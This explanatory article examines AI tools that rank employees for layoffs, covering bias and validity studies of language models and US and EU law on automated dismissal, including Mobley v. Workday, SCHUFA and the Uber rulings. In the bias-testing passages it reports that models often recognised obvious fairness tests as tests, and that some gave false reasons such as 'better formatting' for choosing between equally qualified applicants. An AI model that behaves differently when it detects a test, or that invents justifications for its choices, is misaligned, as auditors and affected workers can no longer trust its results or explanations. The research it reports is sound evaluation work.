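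GPT-5.2 strongly disagreed that men are more effective managers, scoring −2. If it had also agreed that women are more effective, its combined score would have been about −1.5, but the published score is −0.51. It must therefore have disagreed with both statements, and more firmly with the one about men. The same is true of eight other models, although Guey and colleagues describe the models as partly endorsing the claim about women. Rejecting both stereotypes is a sensible answer, so the result for managers is weak evidence of bias.

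Opinions about workers in general may also differ from decisions about individuals, as Guey and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the models they tested leaned towards older workers, while those tested by Bone and colleagues tended to choose younger ones. The two studies used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Results on employment gaps differ in a similar way. All ten models in BiasLab leaned towards the view that people with gaps perform equally well, but according to NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*, older versions of Claude and ChatGPT sorted some résumés wrongly because of a gap for parental leave.

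Given the result in the last row of the table, an HR director who asks a chatbot whether to use AI in personnel decisions will probably get a favourable answer, and shouldn't count it as independent advice.

### A test that includes layoffs

One of the few direct tests is in Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. The chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, in half of the situations and lost something in the other half. In one of the situations involving a loss, the model read managers' assessments of two employees and decided which one to lay off. Each model saw every pair of documents twice, with the names and sexes swapped the second time.

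The models picked women for favourable outcomes 56.4 percent of the time, but picked men for unfavourable outcomes only 51.3 percent of the time. A simple preference for women would have made the two rates about equal. The layoff situation showed no significant difference between men and women. A separate experiment found no significant differences by ethnicity in any model's unfavourable choices.

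This result is reassuring but limited. The layoff scenario produced about 2,000 decisions, too few to rule out a bias of one or two percentage points. Language models wrote all the assessments, which are probably tidier than real ones.

Rozado's results also show that reversing the results of a hiring test can't predict layoffs. The two tasks use different evidence too, since applicants write their own résumés and leave out their failures, while managers write the reviews in a personnel file. A hiring tool looks for a few good people among many, but a layoff tool has to distinguish between the people near the bottom and usually has to choose someone.

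### Whether the advice is consistent

An employee's place on a layoff list shouldn't depend on how a manager phrased the request. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in two ways and found no effect on the gap between Black and White applicants. The order of the files had a small effect, moving the first of four people listed up by 0.11 places on average. Order had a larger effect in Rozado's favourable situations, where the models picked the first person 57 percent of the time, but little or no effect in the unfavourable ones.

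Newer models may therefore be less sensitive to order, although the two studies differ too much to prove it. If an HR department exports its staff list alphabetically, any advantage from the order would go to the same people every time. The department can avoid this by shuffling the files, running the request several times and averaging the results. Averaging also reduces the effect of random variation. Researchers often minimize a model's randomness in their tests, but a manager using an ordinary chatbot usually can't.

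Models differ more from each other when a file contains little information. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested how recent models rate leadership from thin applications. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost everyone the midpoint of the scale, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave weakly documented applicants the lowest score. If an employee's manager never wrote a review and everyone else has a full file, that employee could rank in the middle or at the bottom, depending on which model the company bought.

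An employer also can't easily find out which model is fairest. Guey, Bougault and colleagues put ten models through ten bias tests in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026). Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models by bias agreed no better than chance.

Another weakness of obvious tests is that models can often identify them as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of bias or fairness 89 percent of the time. That rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. They found no significant bias in the disguised version either, but it is the better one for employers to use because it is closer to a real list.

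### Whether the advice identifies the right people

A model can be consistent and unbiased and still choose badly. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using pairs of résumés made so that one applicant was better qualified. They started with a résumé that met a job's requirements, then created the second by removing one to three required qualifications or adding preferred ones.

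Larger and newer models did better. When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-4o mini chose the better applicant in 50 to 59 percent of pairs and GPT-5 in 83 to 90 percent. With three differences, GPT-5 chose the better applicant at least 98 percent of the time. Most errors were refusals to choose, which are fairly harmless in hiring if a person then reads both résumés, but a manager with a quota of cuts will insist on an answer. When the applicants were equally qualified, some models picked one anyway and gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

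This test has a correct answer only because the researchers built one in. In a real layoff, nobody observes how the dismissed employees would have performed if they had stayed. Suppose the insurer that cut 40 of its 400 claims handlers finds a year later that the remaining 360 close an average of 900 claims each. The insurer could not tell from its records whether the 40 would have closed 600 each, which would mean the tool chose well, or 1,100 each, which would mean it chose badly.

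*KWBench* (2026), a set of test problems, also grades a layoff decision against an opinion. In the problem, a chief executive whose company has six months of money left can cut everyone's pay by 40 percent or lay some people off, and both options save the same amount. Of the 50 employees, 42 have signed a petition for the pay cut. A model earns credit for choosing layoffs, on the grounds that the best employees would leave after a pay cut. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the results of both options at this company.

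An employer could get part of the missing comparison in two ways. It could score everyone in a year without layoffs, hide the scores from managers, and check them against performance a year later. When it has to cut jobs, it could also choose by lot among the people closest to the cut-off, whose scores barely differ. Those who stayed would then show roughly how the others would have done. The numbers at one company would be small, but a vendor could combine results from many customers. A vendor that has done neither may be able to show that its tool agrees with managers' past ratings, but it can't show that the tool picks the right people.

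Better models probably make better use of the performance information in an employee's file. But none of these studies measures whether models can predict an employee's future value, so there is no basis for saying how much they have improved at it.

### Faults that a better model would not fix

A name-swap test finds only the bias that the model adds. If a manager writes a grudging review of an employee because she is a woman, the same review goes into both versions of the file. The model can treat "Susan" and "Steven" identically and still pass the manager's prejudice on to the layoff list. The test also misses a productivity total that is low because the employee took leave, or a rating that a clerk entered wrongly. A capable model might flag an odd gap, but it can't recover work that nobody recorded.

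The employer's goal can also be at fault. *HireWatch* (2026) tested whether models would select unlawful questions for job applicants. Adding pressure from the organisation raised the average rate of unlawful selections among six models by 20 to 24 percentage points. Better training can reduce unlawful selections, since several models made none when they had to choose only ten questions. It helps less when the goal is lawful but foolish, like the insurer's aim of keeping whoever would close the most claims.

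## Who is liable under United States law

At-will employment is the default rule in every US state except Montana. It allows an employer to end a job for a poor reason or for none, unless a statute or a contract forbids the reason. If Marta's insurer were American, she could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that the tool compared her with handlers whose claims were easier. She would have to connect her dismissal to something the law protects, such as her sex, her age or a period of medical leave.

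An employer is liable for discriminatory layoffs whatever tool it used to choose them. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by handing a traditional function such as hiring to somebody else. The line manager who signed the layoff list faces much less legal risk. Lin's order cites an earlier appeals court ruling that individual supervisors aren't liable under the main federal laws against job and age discrimination, partly on the reasoning that an employer that has to pay damages will soon correct its supervisors. Managers have less protection under federal leave law, which can define a manager who acts for the company as an employer.

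### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

"Disparate treatment" means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A manager who tells a chatbot to favour younger staff does this as clearly as one who selects older workers for layoffs without AI. In the ResumeTemplates.com survey, some managers said the AI they use for layoffs takes age into account. If the AI counts age against employees over 40, their companies are probably breaking the law.

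Liability is harder to determine when the software relies on a prejudiced person's earlier work, such as a performance review. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a hostile supervisor's report leads an unprejudiced colleague to dismiss someone, but only if the supervisor intended that kind of harm. A prejudiced review that a selection tool uses two years later fits this rule only partly, because the reviewer may not have had a layoff in mind.

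Employees can prove disparate impact without showing that the employer had a bad motive. They must first identify the practice that causes the impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the employees can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. When nobody can separate the parts of a selection process, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, which helps employees who are challenging an opaque score.

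Employers have an easier defence against age discrimination claims, because they can argue that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) involved a layoff much like those that software now supports. Managers had scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, then added points for years of service. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Supreme Court ruled that the employer had to prove its factors were reasonable.

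The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on software and AI in employment decisions. Employees can still sue, because an executive order can't change a statute. Fisher Phillips expects few or no new federal cases, but more private lawsuits and state agency claims.

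The EEOC's retreat probably hurts employees with arbitration agreements most. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that such an agreement doesn't bind the EEOC, because the agency never signed it. The agency could therefore sue a company in open court over a pattern that the company's employees, like those at Meta, must each try to prove in a separate arbitration.

### A layoff that passes one test and fails another

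Suppose a company with 900 men and 100 women lays off 92 people.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 900 | 100 |
| Laid off | 72 (8%) | 20 (20%) |
| Kept | 828 (92%) | 80 (80%) |

The best-known test for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The rule suits hiring, where being selected is the favorable outcome. For a layoff, an employer might instead compare the share of each group it kept. If it kept 80 percent of one group and 92 percent of another, the ratio would be 0.87, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so the layoff would pass.

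But women lost their jobs at 2.5 times the rate of men. If the company had cut both groups at the overall rate of 9.2 percent, about nine women would have lost their jobs, not 20. The standard error, which measures how far apart the two rates would typically fall by chance, is the square root of 0.092 × 0.908 × (1/900 + 1/100), or about 3 percentage points. The actual gap of 12 points is about 3.9 standard errors, while the courts' usual 5 percent threshold is about two. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a thousand.

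The four-fifths rule fails here because most people keep their jobs in most layoffs, so both retention rates are high and their ratio stays close to one. This company could have cut 26 of its 100 women, more than three times the men's rate, and still passed. A vendor's promise that its tool satisfies the rule therefore offers little reassurance about a layoff. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the EEOC warned in now-deleted guidance that passing the rule might not be enough to show that there was no disparate impact.

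A test based on standard errors has the opposite weakness and can miss a real problem in a small company. If a firm with 90 men and 10 women lays off seven men and two women, the rates are nearly the same as before, but a random draw would pick at least two women more than 20% of the time.

Even when a disparity is clear, liability depends partly on what caused it. If 15 of the 20 women worked in an office that the company closed, most of the gap comes from the closure, and the women would have to challenge the decision to close the office instead of the scores. If the gap comes from a productivity total that ignores parental leave, the company will struggle to explain why it needed that measure when it could have divided the total by weeks worked.

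### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor's liability

The main case on whether a software vendor can be liable concerns hiring, but its reasoning extends to layoffs. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software starting in 2017 and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

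Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, so the court had to decide whether federal discrimination law covered a vendor. In July 2024, Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for its customers. But the statutes' definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer, and she held that Workday could be liable as an agent if customers had delegated to its software the job of rejecting applicants.

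Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer who didn't know about this couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor wasn't liable either, nobody would be. This legal responsibility gap would differ from the one Matthias described, because the vendor knows what it did. Lin concluded that the word "agent" closes the gap, whether the agent does the work with people or software.

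Her order lists firing among the functions that an employer might delegate. It distinguishes software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision. A vendor whose program adds up points that the employer chose is therefore probably not an agent. The vendor that trained the insurer's model on other companies' records, and whose predictions determined the layoff list, is much closer to being one. The maker of a general chatbot would probably be hard to hold liable, because a manager who privately asks it for 12 names has hardly delegated the company's layoffs to it.

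In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She found that Workday's use of its recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" people was a unified policy, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. Workday then argued that applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age law. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little because courts had allowed such claims for years. The dispute matters less for layoffs, since *Meacham* already lets employees bring disparate impact claims.

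A ruling in June 2026 may be more useful to laid-off workers. Judge Lin let a claim proceed that Workday's software screened out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In a layoff, a gap in activity data during medical leave could be the same kind of proxy. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday called the claims false and said its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

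The plaintiffs had less success getting evidence. Earlier that month, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An employer that has its lawyers run bias tests on a draft layoff list might also be able to keep the results private. But it generally can't rely on good results in court while withholding bad ones.

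In November 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that each employer decides which features to turn on. It adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that didn't. But most applications end in rejection or silence, so only the rates of each could show a difference. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data Workday handed over didn't include it.

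Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and her rulings don't bind other courts. Employees suing over a layoff would have one advantage over these applicants, because their employer knows the age and sex of everyone it ranked.

### State rules on automated decisions

Several states have added rules of their own. The table shows where the main ones stood in early December 2026.

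| Rule | Takes effect | Covers layoffs? | Notice to the employee | Human review or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | Yes, if no person is properly involved | Before use | Opt-out or appeal to a person |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Probably | Before use, with an explanation afterwards | Human review |
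| California SB 947 | July 2027 | Probably | With the dismissal | Human check beforehand, no appeal |

Only the first two are in force, and neither gives a laid-off employee the right to have a person reconsider the decision.

California's civil rights regulations forbid automated systems that have a disparate impact on grounds such as disability or sex, as Carlton Fields notes in its account of the Meta case. They require employers to keep the systems' data for four years, and they make bias testing, or a failure to test, relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Their definition of an agent includes a company that performs an employer's functions through software, so a vendor in Workday's position would find it harder to argue under state law that it is not an agent. The Illinois amendment forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions including discharge, or to use zip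 codes as a proxy for a protected group. It also requires them to tell employees that they use AI for such decisions.

The California privacy agency's rules come closest to defining meaningful human review. They apply to larger companies that let technology make a significant decision, such as a termination, without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The retail manager who had less than a day to review 12 names had the authority but probably didn't do the analysis. If so, her employer would have to notify employees before using the tool and either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person. A company can avoid these duties by arranging a real review, which seems a sensible incentive.

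Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's newest law, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. In October 2025, he had vetoed an earlier version, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would also have required advance notice to workers, according to HR Dive. He objected that its notice rules were too broad, and the 2026 version dropped the advance notice. Unions sponsored the new bill and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

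Under the California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If it relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. The employer may not use the result if the person can't corroborate it or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) described the law much more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

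The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and must describe the employee's data on request. Dana, whose agency recorded one of her top ratings as a 3, could find the error from that description. But the law gives her no right to see her colleagues' scores or the weights, so she couldn't check whether the error caused her layoff, as a federal employee with a retention register could.

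Several parts of the wording could weaken the law in a layoff:

- It doesn't define a "termination decision". The ordinary meaning includes layoffs, but an employer could argue that the phrase refers to dismissals for misconduct.
- The reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. Someone who confirms that Anna completed 130 units hasn't noticed that she was on leave for half the period.
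- It excludes calculators and databases, so a points scale in a spreadsheet may fall outside it.
- Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't primarily rely on the system. This would greatly help employees who can't see how their employer chose them, but the clause mentions a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and a layoff may be neither.

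The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counts as one violation, a company that lays off 200 people without any review would owe $100,000, which is unlikely to worry a large employer. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can also seek injunctions and punitive damages. The text doesn't expressly give employees a right to sue over a missing review.

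Colorado has retreated furthest from its first plan. Its 2024 act, among the first broad state AI laws, was due to start in February 2026, later delayed to June, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, so the original never took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It applies when a tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists what employers must provide instead, including advance notice, three years of records, an explanation, a chance to correct data and meaningful human review.

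Proskauer lists hiring, promotion, pay and performance management among the employment decisions that the law affects. Layoffs aren't on that list, but it would be strange for the law to cover promotions and not layoffs. The change also shifts work from the employer to the employee. The old act would have required the employer to look for a pattern of discrimination, whereas under the new one Marta would have to notice something wrong and ask before she could get her data corrected and her case reviewed.

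Connecticut's 2026 law goes further than Colorado's on one point by amending the state's discrimination statutes so that the use of an automated tool "shall not be a defense" to a complaint, as quoted by BABL AI. This mostly restates what Lin wrote about delegation, but employees no longer have to argue the point. Employers must also disclose when such a tool is a substantial factor in firing and other decisions, according to the CHRO Association, and vendors must give them the information needed to do so, according to FordHarrison. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules. New York City's better-known law requires bias audits of hiring and promotion tools but doesn't apply to layoffs.

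### What laid-off workers can learn from required disclosures

Employees over 40 who receive a group severance offer get the most useful data, because the employer must include a list of job titles and ages with any waiver of age discrimination claims. An employee can use the list to repeat the calculation in the example above, with age in place of sex. If the employer leaves out the list, the waiver is invalid, and under a 1998 Supreme Court ruling the employee can keep the severance money and still sue.

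The list doesn't include sex, race, disability or leave, so the women in that example couldn't learn from it that the company had laid them off at 2.5 times the men's rate. An employer that offers no severance, or doesn't ask for a waiver, doesn't have to produce the list.

Public layoff notices increasingly include a question about AI, but it concerns the reason for the layoff. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its form whether automation contributed to the layoff. Connecticut has required employers to answer a question about AI or other technological change since October 2026 (Scace, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026). A second California law that Newsom signed in September is stricter. If replacing jobs with AI substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer must state how many jobs are affected, which tasks will be automated and what type of system it will use,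 according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The law covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at sites with at least 75.

None of these notices must explain how the employer chose the people, even if a language model picked every name.

### Union contracts

A union contract can replace at-will employment with stronger protections. Many contracts require layoffs by seniority, which limits a selection tool to little more than sorting a list. Contracts also commonly require just cause for discipline. The Teamsters' national contract with UPS restricts dismissals based solely on GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. That clause concerns misconduct, but a union could negotiate a similar one for layoffs, such as a ban on selecting anyone based on a score alone.

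Unlike an individual employee, a union also generally has a right to the employer's records that it needs to pursue a grievance, which could include a tool's criteria and the scores of everyone the tool ranked. With such records, the Meta employees could have answered many of the questions they had to leave unanswered. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

SB 947 lets a union contract replace the state's protections. The contract must clearly waive the law, set the terms of work and provide "protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't define that phrase, so a weak clause might be enough. A strong union could trade the state's rules for better ones, such as an appeal before a dismissal takes effect.

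### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Members of Congress have proposed national versions of these rules. The No Robot Bosses Act, which senators first introduced in 2023, would stop employers from relying only on automated systems for employment decisions and would require testing and human oversight. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed requiring large companies to report layoffs caused by AI, though the reports would not show how the companies chose whom to lay off. Neither bill has become law.

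Others in Washington have tried to stop the states from acting. A budget bill would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits can delay one or lead a legislature to weaken it. Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's original act, and the Justice Department joined the suit, according to Enterprise DNA. Colorado replaced the act soon afterwards. The suit was still pending when Polis signed the new law and could delay that law too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

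## Workers' rights against automated dismissal in Europe

In most European countries an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone, so employees there have more protection than Americans who work at will. EU data protection law also limits employers' use of machines to make the decision. Most layoff tools only make recommendations, so employees can use this limit only if a court treats the recommendation as the decision.

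### When a recommendation counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers employers that process data about their staff in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job clearly has such effects.

The article allows three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. An employer would struggle to use any of them for a layoff. People can choose whom to lay off, so automating the decision is hardly necessary, and employees who fear for their jobs can't consent freely.

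Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so employers could easily avoid it if any human signature were enough to exempt a layoff. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in December 2023, in a case about credit. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. When she asked about the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

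The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) lists three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

SCHUFA plainly produced its scores automatically, so the dispute was mainly about the first condition (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU read "decision" broadly. Because banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, the score played a determining role and was itself a decision. The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Marta's manager had the same problem as the bank when he told her she had lost her job.

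An insurer dismissed the 40 claims handlers with the lowest predictions. A court applying the SCHUFA ruling to that layoff would probably find that the predictions were the decision and that the line managers' signatures made no difference.

A list that managers sometimes change is harder to classify. Suppose a tool proposes 40 names and managers replace three of them. They have followed the tool 92.5 percent of the time, but the CJEU set no threshold for "almost all cases", so it is unclear whether this qualifies. If the tool is very accurate, managers have good reason to follow it nearly always, which makes its scores look more like decisions and weakens the employer's position. The employer would then need records of what the managers checked.

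SCHUFA involved three parties, and the CJEU stressed this when it described the gap in legal protection. An employer that runs its own selection tool could therefore object that the ruling doesn't apply, because the employer both produces the score and acts on it. But that also makes the employer answerable for the whole process, so it can't refer the employee to somebody else. The remaining question is whether its managers took a real part in the decision, which a Dutch court had already considered in a case about Uber.

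### The drivers dismissed by Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued them in Amsterdam. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, and a drivers' union and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange supported them. In April 2021 the district court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. That was a default judgment, and Uber said it hadn't known about the case, according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*. In separate cases that Uber contested, the court accepted its claim that people had reviewed the dismissals.

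The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that claim on April 4, 2023. One of its three linked judgments concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's defence that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

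On paper, this was a better review than Marta's manager could carry out. But for three of the drivers, Uber could not show how the reviewers had influenced the result, and nothing suggested that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by Fountain Court (2023). According to a case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the reviewers worked in Krakow, and the court had no examples or figures of drivers they had spoken to before deciding whether to close an account permanently. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them first, which made real human involvement plausible.

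Under EU data protection guidelines, a reviewer already needed the authority and competence to change a decision. The Amsterdam ruling also requires companies to show what their reviewers did. The court accepted one conversation as enough, but not two reviewers and a written protocol. A conversation can also give a reviewer information the software lacks, unlike the reminders about responsibility that researchers have tested on reviewers.

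The retail manager who approved 12 names in less than a day might therefore get a mixed result. She could say something about the four people she knew, but for the other eight she could show only that she had read the list twice. Marta's meeting wouldn't help the insurer because it took place after the decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding no human involvement in decisions to block drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Uber had blocked some drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

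Uber has appealed, and no court has yet reviewed the fine. The company denies ever automating permanent account closures and calls the fine disproportionate because it closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That figure covers one of the five years and excludes drivers Uber blocked over suspected fraud. The fine is far larger than the $500 per violation in California's new law.

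### What explanation an employer owes

The GDPR also gives people subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The drivers used this right to ask not only about dismissals but also about how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

The appeal court granted most of these requests. Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors they used and the general weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies argued that this would expose trade secrets, but according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since they could disclose part of the information.

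The drivers didn't get an explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had given two of them only more details about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and the penalty would keep growing until Uber complied. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, quotes the judge as writing that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information".

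Metikoš criticises the appeal court for holding that people have a right to an explanation only when a decision is fully automated. An algorithm may play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and the people affected need an explanation just as much. The Austrian regulator had interpreted the same wording more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch interpretation, an employer that introduces a real human review no longer has to explain the score. The SCHUFA ruling, eight months after the appeal court's, reduces this problem by treating some scores as decisions in themselves.

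In February 2025, the CJEU further clarified what counts as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The law firm CMS sums up the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025).

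The judges suggested that a company could tell the person how different data would have changed the result. Suppose the tool predicted that Marta would close 620 claims, and the insurer kept everyone above 700. If the insurer told her that a handler with her record on ordinary claims would have scored 1,040, she would see that she lost her job because she had moved to injury claims. Tomas, whose low score nobody can explain, might get a similar list of possible changes and find nothing wrong in it.

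A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which matters in a layoff because an employee's rank depends on colleagues' scores as well as their own. A European employee may therefore need a judge to review the ranking for them, whereas a US federal employee can inspect the whole retention register.

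### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's most direct rule on dismissal by software covers only people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Under the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, a human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's contract or account, whether the worker is an employee or self-employed. The platform must give written reasons, and the worker can ask it to review the decision.

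The directive also addresses a problem that Marta's manager faced. The people who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A reviewer who risks their own job by objecting has much less authority in practice than their position formally gives them.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by December 1. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) adds a fourth country to the count. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is among the countries tagged in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*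 (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report.

Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and the government didn't plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. A directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until a country has turned it into national law, but drivers in the other 23 countries can still use the GDPR in the meantime.

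The directive wouldn't protect Marta even in Italy, because an insurance company isn't a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers, including a requirement that a person decide on dismissals.

### What the AI Act will require of employers

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if their intended purpose is to make decisions about promotion or termination, or to evaluate workers' performance. A system can escape this category if it does only minor or preparatory work, but not if it profiles people. Ranking staff by predicted performance is profiling, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by calling the result a recommendation.

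An employer that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to endanger people's rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
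- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using it in the workplace

These duties address several faults at Marta's insurer. The vendor would have to describe the tool's limits in its instructions, and the personnel department would have to consider whether records from other insurers suited its own staff. But time isn't on the list, so the retail manager's employer could train her, give her authority and still send her the names on Thursday for approval by Friday noon. Her lawyers would have to argue that "support" includes enough time to do the work.

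When Metikoš wrote about the Uber rulings, the draft Act gave the people affected no right to an explanation, but the final version does. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask the employer what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so it could fill much of the gap that Metikoš identified.

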